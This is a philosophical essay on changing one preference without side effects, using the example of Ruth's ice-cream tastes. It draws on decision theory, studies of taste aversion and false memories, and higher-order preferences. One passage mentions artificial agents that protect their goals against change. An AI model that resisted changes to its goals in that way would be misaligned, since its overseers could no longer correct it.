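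Even when an additive form exists, its numbers may not measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a quantity that depends on consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, an additive form that ranks lives in the same order. But this person values better health more if they will live longer to enjoy it. They would naturally say that a quality of life of 0.6 is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, whereas the additive form puts the halfway point at about 0.45. Their preferences lack difference independence, the property that an improvement in one feature is worth the same whatever the others are. Some theorists doubt that comparing the sizes of improvements means anything, but one way to give it a meaning is to ask how much a person would pay for each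 improvement, as the pie example does.

### Vanilla with pie

Without pie, vanilla is worth $10 to Ruth and chocolate $8. With pie, vanilla is worth $14 and chocolate $9. The two flavours cost the same, so we can ignore their price, but pie costs an extra $2. That leaves vanilla with pie worth $12 and chocolate with pie worth $7, so Ruth orders vanilla with pie.

Here are her values, with the price of pie subtracted, before and after three possible edits.

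| | Vanilla alone | Vanilla with pie | Chocolate alone | Chocolate with pie | Ruth orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 12 | 8 | 7 | Vanilla with pie |
| Add 6 to chocolate | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | Chocolate alone |
| Add 3 to chocolate | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 | Vanilla with pie |
| Swap the flavours | 8 | 7 | 10 | 12 | Chocolate with pie |

Adding 6 to the value of chocolate everywhere makes Ruth prefer it to vanilla with or without pie, so the surgeon has kept the promise even by von Wright's standard. Pie is still worth $4 to her with vanilla and $1 with chocolate. Yet she stops ordering it, because it was worth its price only with vanilla, which she no longer orders.

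This result does not depend on the exact numbers. Suppose we know only that, after the operation, Ruth prefers chocolate both with pie and without, and that she still wants pie with vanilla but not with chocolate. Then she ranks chocolate alone first, followed by chocolate with pie, vanilla with pie, and vanilla alone. Computer scientists represent such preferences in a diagram called a CP-net (conditional preference network), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each feature has a table of preferences, and an arrow from one feature to another shows that the first affects preferences about the second. Ruth's diagram has an arrow from flavour to pie. Reversing the single entry in her flavour table, without changing her pie table, is enough to change her top choice from vanilla with pie to chocolate without it.

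Adding only 3 puts chocolate ahead without pie but leaves vanilla ahead with it. Ruth still orders vanilla with pie, so a surgeon who watched her in the restaurant would think the operation had failed. But she would order chocolate if the kitchen ran out of pie. By von Wright's standard, she no longer prefers either flavour to the other.

Between these two edits, the changes come one at a time. When neither flavour comes with pie, Ruth prefers chocolate to vanilla once the surgeon adds more than $2. She changes her order above $4, but when both flavours come with pie, she prefers chocolate only above $5. If the surgeon adds $4.50, she orders chocolate without pie, although she would still choose vanilla if both came with pie.

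Swapping the flavours does change what pie is worth with each one, though it looks tidier because Ruth goes from vanilla with pie to chocolate with pie and keeps the rest of her order. Pie now adds $4 to chocolate and only $1 to vanilla, so when the restaurant has only vanilla, she turns down the pie she used to order with it. The swap reverses all six comparisons between the four desserts. Only four reverse when the surgeon adds 6, which is the fewest possible if chocolate is to win both with pie and without.

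The general rule behind the first edit is simple. Suppose a surgeon adds an amount *a*(*f*) that depends only on the flavour, so that

*U\**(*f*, *r*) = *U*(*f*, *r*) + *a*(*f*).

If an edit adds an amount to Ruth's utilities that depends only on flavour, that amount cancels whenever she compares two outcomes with the same flavour. All her conditional preferences about everything else therefore keep the same direction and strength, even if her original utilities are not additive. Conversely, if an edit leaves every utility difference at a fixed flavour unchanged, it must add the same amount to every outcome with that flavour, so the amount depends only on flavour.

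Comparisons between different flavours can change, however, because the gap between (*f*, *r*) and (*f′*, *r′*) shifts by *a*(*f*) − *a*(*f′*). This can make a different combination best. Once Ruth switches to chocolate, she wants whatever goes best with it. If that differs from what goes best with vanilla, her choices about the rest will change even though her conditional preferences about it have not.

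A cleverer edit would not avoid this. If Ruth ends up choosing chocolate from the full menu, and still prefers chocolate without pie to chocolate with it, she will not order pie. A surgeon can preserve either her preferences about pie with each flavour or her habit of ordering it, but not both. Both would survive only if the same accompaniment were best with vanilla and with chocolate, which is always true when her preferences about everything else are separable from flavour.

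Perhaps the trouble is in how the example divides up a dessert. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention a diner who prefers pizza to steak but would rather have pizza today and steak tomorrow than pizza on both days. They report that many authors blame such cases on a poor choice of features and would add variety as a feature. Ruth's dessert could similarly have three features: the flavour, the pie, and how well the two go together. The match is worth $4 for vanilla with pie and $1 for chocolate with pie. Adding 6 to chocolate then changes only the value of a flavour, while the swap also changes the value of the matches.

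Calling the match a separate feature helps describe what each edit does, but it doesn't let the surgeon or the waiter vary the match separately. Nobody can serve Ruth chocolate with pie and still give her the match that vanilla has with pie. The standard theorems about additive preferences assume that every level of each feature can occur with every level of the others, and Bouyssou and Pirlot note that results are hard to get without this assumption.

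### How separable real tastes are

Decision analysts routinely assume separability. Smith and Dyer cite a study for the US Air Force that compared 43 proposed systems by adding up scores on 134 attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot call some form of the assumption almost universal in their field, but stress that counterexamples are easy to find. A sum is much easier to work with than a separate judgement about every combination, so the assumption's popularity is weak evidence about how people's preferences fit together. Some authors doubt that there are fixed parts to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people construct their overall preferences when asked for them. If they are right, Ruth may have no standing value for vanilla that a surgeon could raise or lower.

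If she does have such a preference, it is probably separable from most of her life. Her choice between two jobs or two candidates for mayor is unlikely to depend on which ice cream she had eaten. The exceptions are likely to be choices closely related to the dessert, and not all of them work the way pie does.

Even when a taste is perfectly separable, changing it can change which maker a person buys from. Suppose ice cream made by Bruno is worth an extra $3 to Ruth, whatever the flavour, but Bruno makes only vanilla. His vanilla is worth $13 to her and another shop's chocolate is worth $8, so she goes to Bruno. After the surgeon adds $6 to the value she places on chocolate, the other shop's is worth $14 and she goes there instead. She is as loyal to Bruno as before, and would return to him if he started making chocolate, because his would be worth $17. When preferences are additive, changing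 her taste in flavour leaves her other choices unchanged only if she can have the same other options with either flavour.

A strict vegan commitment gives better protection. Suppose Ruth will not eat dairy however good it tastes, and lets flavour decide only between ice creams that are equally acceptable on that score. Theorists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. No change in how much she likes chocolate could then lead her to eat dairy. If avoiding dairy were merely worth $20 to her, a surgeon who added $25 to chocolate would make her give it up for a bowl of dairy chocolate, even with dairy-free vanilla on the menu. (Why she is a vegan, and whether her reasons also affect her tastes, is a separate matter.)

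If Ruth is allergic to nuts, which only some chocolate ice cream contains, a modest increase in her taste for chocolate will not outweigh the harm of eating ice cream with nuts in it. If she is allergic to cocoa, she cannot have the flavour without the illness. After the operation she would prefer chocolate, other things being equal, but she would still order vanilla to avoid getting ill. Her behaviour in ice cream parlours might not change, although she would now be missing something she had never wanted before.

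Sharing works like the pie example, except that someone else may lose out. Suppose Ruth often splits a tub of ice cream with her brother, who likes vanilla and can't stand chocolate, and his enjoyment is worth $5 to her. A tub of vanilla is worth $10 to her alone and $15 shared, while chocolate is worth $8 either way. If the surgeon adds $6 to the value of chocolate, she eats chocolate when she is alone but still chooses vanilla, by $15 to $14, when they share. If the surgeon adds $8 instead, chocolate is worth $16 and she buys it even when they share. She cares about her brother's enjoyment exactly as much as before, but he no longer gets any ice cream he likes.

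## The beliefs, reasons and associations behind a taste

In the examples so far, a surgeon changed how much Ruth values a flavour. Outside thought experiments, people change each other's preferences by telling them things or pointing out something they had overlooked. Food poisoning can also change a preference. All three work by changing a belief, reason or association behind a preference, and that same belief, reason or association may be behind other preferences too.

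### One reversal, three causes

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) contains a standard formula for how preferences depend on beliefs. Jeffrey treats the things people rank as propositions, such as "Ruth eats chocolate ice cream this afternoon". A proposition can come true in several ways. Its desirability is the average value of those ways, where the weight of each is its probability if the proposition is true. In symbols,

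*V*(*X*) = Σ *V*(*X* and *S*ᵢ) × *P*(*S*ᵢ | *X*),

where *X* is the option and the *S*ᵢ are circumstances of which exactly one will hold.

Suppose again that Ruth thinks chocolate gives her migraines, but only sometimes. Chocolate without a migraine is worth 12 to her, and a migraine costs her 20, so chocolate with a migraine is worth −8. She puts the risk at 30%. Vanilla carries no risk and is worth 10. Then

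*V*(chocolate) = 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−8) = 6,

and she prefers vanilla. Here are three ways to reverse that preference. The last column shows what a pill that reliably prevents migraines would be worth to her if she had already decided on chocolate, which is the risk multiplied by the cost.

| | Risk of migraine | Cost of migraine | Chocolate without migraine | Desirability of chocolate | Worth of the pill |
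|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| New belief | 5% | 20 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| New taste | 30% | 20 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| New attitude to migraines | 30% | 5 | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

If the menu offers only vanilla and chocolate, Ruth orders chocolate in all three cases. The new belief and the new taste even make chocolate desirable to the same degree. But the three changes affect the rest of her life differently. If she now believes that chocolate is fairly safe, she will also drink cocoa, eat brownies, and serve chocolate cake to a friend who gets migraines. If her taste has changed, she still thinks chocolate is risky and would still pay well for the pill. If she has stopped minding migraines so much, she may become careless about other migraine triggers, such as red wine and late nights.

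The three changes also respond differently to evidence. Suppose Ruth keeps a careful diary and finds that chocolate does give her a migraine 30% of the time. She gives up her new belief, chocolate falls back to 6, and she returns to vanilla. The diary would not affect the new taste, because she already put the risk at 30%.

The new belief may not change Ruth's taste at all, since migraines aside she preferred chocolate from the start, by 12 to 10.

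"Chocolate without a migraine" can also come true in several ways, since the ice cream might be fresh or stale, and Jeffrey's formula applies again to each of them. There need not be a level at which beliefs stop mattering. Richard Bradley, whose model of changing tastes applied to the two cafés, concludes that even a basic preference, such as preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, depends on beliefs.

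That conclusion is compatible with brute tastes, because a belief can change a preference without being a reason for it. Suppose vanilla no longer appeals to Ruth after she hears that her grandfather, who used to make vanilla ice cream for her, has died. The news changed her preference, but she learned nothing about vanilla from it. Her old preference was not based on the belief that he was alive, the way her avoidance of chocolate was based on her belief about migraines. A finite mind cannot hold an endless series of preferences, each based on another, and preferences based on each other in a circle would make poor reasons. So some preferences are probably not based on any others, and a liking for a flavour is an obvious candidate.

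### When a different property comes to matter

In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List describe how a preference can change without new information or new values. Each option has properties, only some of which motivate the agent at any time. The agent also has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, and she prefers one option to another if the motivating properties of the first rank above those of the second. Her preference can therefore change when different properties come to motivate her.

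Suppose vanilla reminds Ruth of her grandfather, who used to make it, chocolate is rich, and strawberry has neither property. She ranks the reminder above richness, and richness above having neither. While both properties motivate her, she prefers vanilla to chocolate and chocolate to strawberry. Then the reminder stops motivating her, perhaps because she has grown used to his absence. Vanilla now has no property that motivates her, so she puts chocolate first and is indifferent between vanilla and strawberry. She still knows that her grandfather made the vanilla, and she still ranks the properties the same way.

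A list of flavours would show only some of the side effects of this reversal. Ruth has lost her preference for vanilla over strawberry, but she may also care less about her grandfather's armchair and the songs he used to sing, because they, like vanilla, mattered to her as reminders of him. The surgeon could limit the damage by targeting a property that few other things share. Vanilla's taste is a better target than its association with her grandfather, though custard and many cakes share that taste.

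Some reversals are impossible on this account. If Ruth dislikes richness so much that she ranks it below having no motivating property at all, a shift in what motivates her can at best make her indifferent between chocolate and vanilla. To make her prefer chocolate, the surgeon would have to change the ranking of properties, and Dietrich and List do not describe how that could happen. Their ranking also looks very much like a preference. If it is one, they have explained changes in Ruth's preferences between flavours by a deeper preference that stays the same.

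### What behaviour leaves open

A surgeon might try to find out what changed by watching Ruth's choices afterwards. How much she would pay for the pill seems to help, since she would pay much more after a change of taste than after a change of belief. This inference assumes that Ruth chooses whatever is most desirable to her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what can be inferred without an assumption of that kind.

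The model represents an agent with a reward function *R*, which captures what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. In the ideal case, the observer knows the agent's policy π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

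Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore cannot rule out any hypothesis about what the agent wants.

Suppose Ruth leaves the clinic and orders chocolate wherever she goes. She may want to do exactly what she does, but she could also want nothing, or want the opposite of everything she does and choose the worst option every time. The surgeon should worry about a less bizarre possibility, that Ruth still prefers vanilla and the operation has damaged the connection between her preferences and her actions. Asking her would not settle the matter, because her answers are also behaviour.

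Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify what Ruth wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such pair must contain enough information to generate the agent's behaviour. The three strange explanations contain little else, so they are among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra instructions, so a sensible account of Ruth is about as simple as one in which she wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

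The sensible account is probably longer than the strange ones because it has to describe real human biases, which are full of detail. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity depend on what counts as a reasonable language. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer was the shortest, but only if they already knew the right answer.

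People still judge each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative, and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Using these assumptions, Ruth's friends can reasonably conclude that she now likes chocolate. Preferences can still be real and knowable under the theorem, but no record of what Ruth does can establish on its own that "her preference changed and the rest of her mind did not", because that claim depends on where the observer draws the line between wanting and everything else.

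Long observation has another problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that behaviour often produces new preferences. If the surgeon watches Ruth eat chocolate every day for a month, eating it may alter her taste.

### Can one attitude change alone?

Some philosophers think that no attitude could change by itself, however skilled the surgeon. They are holists about the mind. Davidson, for example, held that a belief is the belief it is partly because of its place in a pattern of other beliefs. Nobody could believe that a tub contains vanilla ice cream without also believing a fair amount about tubs, food and cold things. An argument against isolated change starts from this idea:

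1. An attitude's relations to the person's other attitudes make it the attitude it is.
2. When one attitude changes, the attitudes related to it no longer have all the same relations.
3. An attitude that loses any of the relations that made it what it was is no longer the same attitude.
4. Therefore, when one attitude changes, the attitudes related to it change too.

If every attitude is related to every other, at least indirectly, the argument implies that they all change at once.

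If the first premise covers all relations, the conclusion follows, but so do some absurdities. Ruth would acquire a new set of attitudes every time she looked at a clock, and no two people would ever share a belief. The surgeon could not even reverse Ruth's preference, because her attitudes to chocolate before and after the operation would have different contents, and so no single pair of flavours would have changed order.

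Davidson's example supports only the weaker claim that an attitude needs enough of the right relations. The third premise is then false, because an attitude can lose a few relations and remain the same attitude. Ruth's belief that chocolate comes from cocoa beans does not become a different belief when she starts to enjoy chocolate more. The relations that matter most may not change. Before the operation, her preference combined with her belief about which tub is which to make her reach for the vanilla. Afterwards, they combine in the same way to make her reach for the chocolate.

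The weaker holism is still a problem for an operation that changes only Ruth's ranking. Vanilla still tastes better to her, it still reminds her of her grandfather, and she knows nothing new in favour of chocolate. If a preference is a total evaluation, as Hausman argues, it is hard to see what her new one could be an evaluation of. When her friends ask what is good about chocolate, she has no answer that she would find convincing. She seems to have an urge to eat chocolate but no judgement in its favour. To give her one, the surgeon would have to change something that could support it.

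In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that desires respond to reasons, which are facts about the things desired, whereas likings and dislikings of sensations do not. Parfit disliked the feel of velvet, but he had no reason to dislike it and was not making a mistake. A desire to touch velvet, however, could be more or less reasonable, depending partly on whether the person enjoyed the feeling.

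If Parfit is right, Ruth's liking for vanilla does not rest on any belief, so the surgeon could make chocolate taste better to her without contradicting anything she thinks or leaving any of her judgements unsupported. The first premise of the holist argument is also least plausible here, since a newborn baby can enjoy something sweet before it has many other attitudes that the enjoyment could be related to.

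Making Ruth like chocolate more would still change her other attitudes. She would have a new reason to order it, and her desires would change accordingly. She would presumably also notice that she enjoys chocolate more and form a new belief about her taste. But these changes follow from the liking in the ordinary way, and she could explain all of them to her friends. If the aim is for Ruth's attitudes to make sense afterwards, changing the liking and letting the ranking follow looks much better than changing the ranking directly.

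One objection is that likings seem to respond to beliefs. For example, a diner may stop enjoying a stew after learning that it contains horse. Parfit could reply that the discovery causes the dislike, or changes the experience of eating, without being a reason to dislike the taste. This would defend his claim about reasons, but it is less help to someone trying to change one preference without side effects, because causes produce side effects as readily as reasons do. Experiments are needed to find out how far tastes depend on beliefs in practice.

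### Learning to dislike a food

Ilene Bernstein's *Development of food aversions during illness* (1994) reviews evidence that people can acquire a dislike despite what they believe. The evidence includes her 1978 experiment, which tested whether children with cancer would turn against a food they had eaten shortly before chemotherapy made them ill.

Bernstein used a maple and black walnut ice cream called Mapletoff, which the children were unlikely to have eaten before. Her former student Mitchell Roitman describes the design in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (2022). Children were randomly assigned to eat Mapletoff or play with a toy before receiving drugs that cause nausea or vomiting. Another comparison group ate Mapletoff before receiving drugs that do not upset the stomach. According to a review, *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception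 and food hedonics*, the children ate the ice cream 15 to 60 minutes before treatment, and Bernstein offered it again two to four weeks later.

Children who had eaten Mapletoff before receiving nauseating drugs were much less willing to eat it again than children in the comparison groups, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 3.06). The study controlled for most confounding factors. Neither the drugs alone nor having eaten Mapletoff once before put children off it, but the combination did.

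A later test is the most useful for Ruth's case because it checked for a side effect. Bernstein offered the children a choice between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour, Hawaiian Delight. The children who had eaten Mapletoff once before the nauseating drugs still avoided it months later, but they ate as much ice cream in total as the others. Neither Bernstein nor Roitman mentions a test with maple syrup or walnuts, which would have been a harder test of whether the aversion was limited to Mapletoff.

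The children's aversion also seems to have been independent of their beliefs. Bernstein reports that people develop strong aversions even when they know that the food did not make them ill. Rats acquire them even if they are under anaesthetic while the drug takes effect. *Classical Conditioning* recounts that the psychologist Martin Seligman ate béarnaise sauce on a filet mignon, fell ill that night, and afterwards could not bear the sauce. He later learned that he had probably had flu, but the sauce still tasted bad to him. If his dislike had rested on the belief that the sauce was dangerous, it should have faded once he learned this. Its persistence is what one would expect if likings do not respond to reasons.

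Allergies provide a contrast. Bernstein describes a survey in which Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin asked people about foods to which they were allergic. Those whose allergy caused nausea said that they disliked the taste. Those who got hives or mouth sores avoided the food but liked it as much as ever, and wished that they could eat it. Both groups had good reason to believe that the food would harm them. The belief was enough to change what they ate, but only nausea seems to have changed what they liked. (The survey compared people who already had different allergies, so it cannot rule out other differences between them.)

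Besides being unpleasant, nausea would be a poor way to change Ruth's taste. Aversions form much less readily to familiar foods than to new ones, and vanilla is among the foods she knows best. The review of children's cancer treatment also covers a study of familiar foods, in which 62.5% of children on nauseating drugs formed aversions, but so did 35.4% of children on other drugs. Nausea may therefore account for an aversion in only about a quarter of the children on nauseating drugs.

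The method would also reduce Ruth's liking for vanilla without increasing her liking for chocolate. She might come to prefer chocolate to vanilla, but she would probably come to prefer strawberry and pistachio to vanilla as well, which would change many more comparisons than she agreed to.

Aversions can also spread to foods with a similar taste. In *Strong Aversive Conditioning Triggers a Long-Lasting Generalized Aversion*, researchers gave animals saccharin together with a drug that causes sickness. After a high dose, the animals also avoided salt, and were still avoiding it three days later. After half that dose, they avoided salt for less than a day. The high-dose animals stopped avoiding salt after tasting it once more, but their aversion to saccharin remained strong. The side effect was therefore separable from the target change. A weaker treatment reduced it, and letting the animals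 find out that salt was harmless removed it.

### A false memory of strawberry ice cream

In other experiments, researchers tried to change tastes by changing beliefs. In *False beliefs about fattening foods can have healthy consequences* (2005), Daniel Bernstein, Laney, Loftus and colleagues suggested to 228 people, but not to another 107, that a fattening food had made them ill in childhood. Only a minority of those told this about strawberry ice cream came to believe it. A second experiment using only strawberry ice cream produced the same pattern.

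Most studies of this kind have two sessions a week apart. In the first, participants rate how sure they are that various things happened to them before age ten, and how much they like each of about 60 foods. In the second, they receive a profile that appears to be based on their answers, with one false event among the true-sounding ones. Then they fill in the questionnaires again. Some also rate how willing they would be to eat various foods at a party or order them in a restaurant.

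Ten years later, Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015) pooled the data from eight such experiments in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events*. They analysed 1,369 people, 832 of whom had received a false suggestion, and left out anyone who had thought from the start that the event probably happened. Some suggestions were negative, like the one about strawberry ice cream, and others were positive, such as that the participant had loved asparagus on first trying it.

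The aim was to find out whether the suggestion changed preferences directly or by changing beliefs. In standardized units, the link between receiving the suggestion and believing more in the event had a strength of 0.24, and the link between belief and preference had a strength of 0.26. Multiplying these gives the strength of the path through belief:

0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06.

The total link between suggestion and preference was also 0.06. It fell to −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, once the analysis accounted for belief. So on average the suggestion had very little effect, and all of it seems to have gone through belief.

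The effect was larger among people who believed the suggestion. Preferences were rated on an eight-point scale, with scores for negative suggestions reversed so that higher numbers always mean a shift in the suggested direction. The control group averaged 4.31, participants who did not believe the suggestion averaged 4.18, and those who believed it averaged 4.99. Those who said they remembered the event averaged 5.59, but there were only 59 of them, and they did not differ significantly from the other believers. Believing that the event happened was apparently enough to shift a preference, even without remembering it.

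The role of belief is less certain than it appears from these figures. The experimenters controlled who received the suggestion, but not who believed it. Some experiments did not record how much participants liked the food beforehand, so the pooled analysis used only ratings taken afterwards. Someone who had never much liked strawberry ice cream might find it easier to believe that it had once made her ill. In that case, her existing dislike would explain part of the link between belief and preference.

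The method is also unreliable. According to the review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, between 18% and 53% of participants in such studies clearly accepted the false feedback. The method may have failed with chocolate chip cookies because most students have eaten many of them without getting ill, which is evidence against the story.

The pooled analysis covers only the food in the suggestion, although participants rated dozens of foods and the questionnaires could have shown whether a dislike of strawberry ice cream spread to strawberry jam or to other ice cream. In a later experiment, reported in *Personalized and not general suggestion produces false autobiographical memories and suggestion-consistent behavior*, Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues (2012) gave participants a personal but false suggestion about peach yogurt, then invited them to a taste test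 of several yogurts and crackers one week or one month later. Participants ate less of the peach yogurt but no less of anything else, and the effect was as strong after a month as after a week. Geraerts, Loftus and others (2008) had already found that people who came to believe a false story about egg salad ate fewer egg salad sandwiches four months later.

The peach yogurt result is about as close as these experiments have come to an isolated change of preference, judging by what people eat. But the false belief is itself a side effect, and it can have further effects that the taste test could not detect. Someone who believes peach yogurt once made her ill may tell her doctor so, or wonder why her mother never mentioned it.

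It is also unclear what sort of preference these participants acquired. A stomach upset at the age of six is weak evidence that peach yogurt is dangerous now, so the belief is a rather poor reason to avoid it. It may have acted more as a cause that changed how the food seemed, like Ruth's news about her grandfather. *Healthier Eating Could Be Just a False Memory Away* reports an experiment with positive suggestions, involving 231 people, that points the same way. Those who came to believe that they had loved asparagus as children liked it more, were willing to pay more for it, and found photographs of it more appetizing. That looks like a change in liking, though people who think of themselves as asparagus lovers might rate the photographs accordingly.

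One way to find out would be to tell participants the truth and then measure their preferences again. A preference that depends on the false belief should disappear, as Ruth's confidence in chocolate did when she consulted her diary. But a new liking might outlast the belief that caused it, like Seligman's dislike of béarnaise sauce.

The positive suggestions are more promising for Ruth because they would make her like chocolate more without making vanilla disgusting. They also had larger effects than the negative ones in the pooled analysis. Bernstein and colleagues warn that this comparison may be unfair, because "you loved asparagus" is vaguer than "you got sick eating egg salad", and people may accept vague suggestions about their past more easily.

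### When the target is a value

Values such as ambition and kindness are closely connected to many of a person's other attitudes, while a liking for peach yogurt is connected to few. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Achievement, for instance, is roughly opposite benevolence, because pursuing personal success often conflicts with looking after other people.

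Gregory Maio and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, tested whether a change in one part of the circle of values affects the rest. In their first experiment, they changed how important people considered one set of values and then measured the others too. Compatible values became more important and opposing values less important, while values at right angles to the target stayed about the same. Unusually, the study was designed to find side effects, and they appeared where the theory predicted.

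In other experiments in the series, people whom researchers subtly reminded of achievement did better at puzzles and were less helpful to the experimenter. Reminders of benevolence had the opposite effects. Many findings from this kind of priming have since failed to replicate, so the first experiment is better evidence. But some of the pattern in that experiment may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Someone who has just said that ambition matters more to her than she had thought may feel she should rate something else lower.

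If the pattern is real, changing one value alone would be much harder than changing one taste alone. A surgeon who made Ruth more ambitious could expect her to become less kind, but nothing in the taste test suggests that people who went off peach yogurt wanted crackers any less. The pattern still falls well short of the holist's conclusion that everything changes at once, since some values did not change.

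## Preferences about one's own preferences

People often have views about how ambitious or kind they want to be, but few have views about whether they should like peach yogurt. This difference matters to a surgeon changing a preference, because a patient who wants to keep the preference will mind losing it, and the procedure may also change how the patient feels about having it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made preferences about one's own preferences central to his 1971 account of what a person is. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat vanilla ice cream. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants that craving not to determine what he does. Frankfurt called someone who never takes sides among his own desires a wanton. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that an addict can be wanton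 about his addiction in particular if he has no preference about whether his desire to take the drug or his desire to abstain prevails. A person could likewise be wanton about ice cream and still have firm views about her other desires.

Someone has a higher-order preference if she would rather have one preference than another. This is the comparative version of a second-order desire. Yu points out in *Hidden Desires* that a person may want potato chips without wanting to keep wanting them. But a lifelong Boston Red Sox fan whose support for the team is part of who she is also wants to remain a fan. Someone who likes vanilla may or may not want to keep liking it.

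### Three people who eat vanilla

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences from extended ones. Limited preferences rank situations for someone whose preferences stay the same. Extended preferences also rank having one set of preferences against having another. He imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same extent. One would exchange his taste for fine food for a taste for music, as long as he then had enough music to enjoy, and the other would not.

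Suppose that Ruth, her cousin Leo and Bruno the ice cream maker all enjoy vanilla more than chocolate and always eat it. Ruth wants whichever flavour she enjoys more. Bruno wants vanilla whether or not he enjoys it more, because he thinks people should eat what they sell. Leo wants whichever flavour he enjoys more, but he also wants that flavour to be vanilla, because he thinks of liking vanilla as a family tradition. Here is how each of them now values three outcomes.

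| | Enjoys vanilla more, eats vanilla | Enjoys chocolate more, eats chocolate | Enjoys chocolate more, eats vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Bruno | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Leo | 13 | 10 | 8 |

If a surgeon makes chocolate taste better to Ruth, Leo and Bruno, Ruth and Leo switch to chocolate, but Bruno keeps eating vanilla. Judged by their present preferences, Ruth loses nothing by switching and Leo loses 3 units. To make Bruno prefer chocolate, the surgeon would also have to change what he wants, which would leave him 2 units worse off by his present preferences.

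Bruno and Leo would both object to being made to prefer chocolate, but for different reasons. Bruno wants to keep preferring vanilla so that he will keep eating it. If he were guaranteed only vanilla for the rest of his life, he would have no reason to mind preferring chocolate. The same guarantee would make things worse for Leo, because he would lose the family taste and also have to eat the flavour he enjoyed less.

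Only Ruth's case is simple. In Voorhoeve's notation, slightly simplified, *v*ₜ(*S*, *t*′) is the value that a person with preferences of type *t* gives to being in situation *S* with preferences of type *t*′. The operation does not change this function for Ruth. Voorhoeve gives a similar example of a woman who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but prefers steak by the time the day arrives. She ranks everything by the pleasure it gives her, so she can compare all four combinations of taste and meal by an unchanged standard.

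Leo's higher-order preference could also survive the operation, but then he would enjoy chocolate and wish he didn't, a conflict he never had before. Bruno's could not survive, because he wanted to keep preferring vanilla so that he would keep eating it. Once he wants chocolate, the same reasoning gives him a motive to keep preferring chocolate. The surgeon does not have to change this attitude separately, because it changes with what Bruno wants.

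### Carrots, peppers and friends

In a 2015 online exchange, two people discussed whether anyone has reason to resist a change in their preferences. One had been reading about artificial agents that protect their goals, and could not see how to justify resisting a change that also altered the related higher-order preferences. The other, who liked carrots and disliked bell peppers, imagined painlessly swapping these tastes and saw no reason to seek or avoid the swap.

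The same person had said earlier that they would want a reason before giving up their liking for carrots, and doubted that they could find one. The two remarks are consistent, because losing that liking would leave them one fewer vegetable to enjoy, while the reversal replaces one with another. But they could think of plenty of reasons to give up a liking for cheeseburgers, starting with their health.

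They then imagined liking Alex, disliking Chris, and reversing those feelings. Here they hoped to have reasons for liking Alex. If they had none, and the reversal caused no great awkwardness, perhaps Alex and Chris were interchangeable, which might be a sign to choose friends more carefully. They suggested looking for the point at which a person starts to mind a change in preferences. For example, someone might agree to stop preferring tall friends to short ones, but refuse to start preferring friends who kick orphans to friends who help them.

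Reasons explain only part of the contrast between vegetables and friends. Suppose Chris is as kind and funny as Alex. Most people would still refuse the reversal, even though their reasons for liking Alex would apply equally to Chris. Voorhoeve's account of friendship fits this case better, because it holds that deep friendship includes being ready to take steps to keep caring about the friend. A higher-order preference is therefore part of the friendship itself, but not part of liking carrots. Alex would also lose a friend in the reversal, whereas carrots have no interests that a change in taste could harm.

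### Changing a want to get what one wants

Sometimes having a preference prevents a person from getting what she prefers. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, argues that it is then rational to change the preference, with a pill if necessary. In one of the paper's puzzles, someone will receive a million dollars tonight if by then she wants to drink a poison tomorrow that would make her temporarily nauseous. She does not have to drink it to receive the money.

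Macintosh proposes that your preferences are rational only if you could not satisfy them better by adopting different ones. Suppose you want as many of your neighbour's marbles as you can get. The neighbour is tired of guarding them, and will give you five if you come to want exactly five. Refusing gets you none, so by this standard you should change. In a harder version, the neighbour will give you five only if you come to hate marbles. You would then own five marbles and wish you had none. Macintosh concedes that this looks no better than refusing, but defends the change because you can choose only by the preferences you have when you choose, and at that point you still prefer five marbles to none.

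One objection is that anyone who wants something also wants to still want it when she gets it. Macintosh replies that people buy life insurance because they want their families to have money after they die, when they themselves will no longer want anything. So wanting something does not in general include wanting to go on wanting it, although someone may have both preferences.

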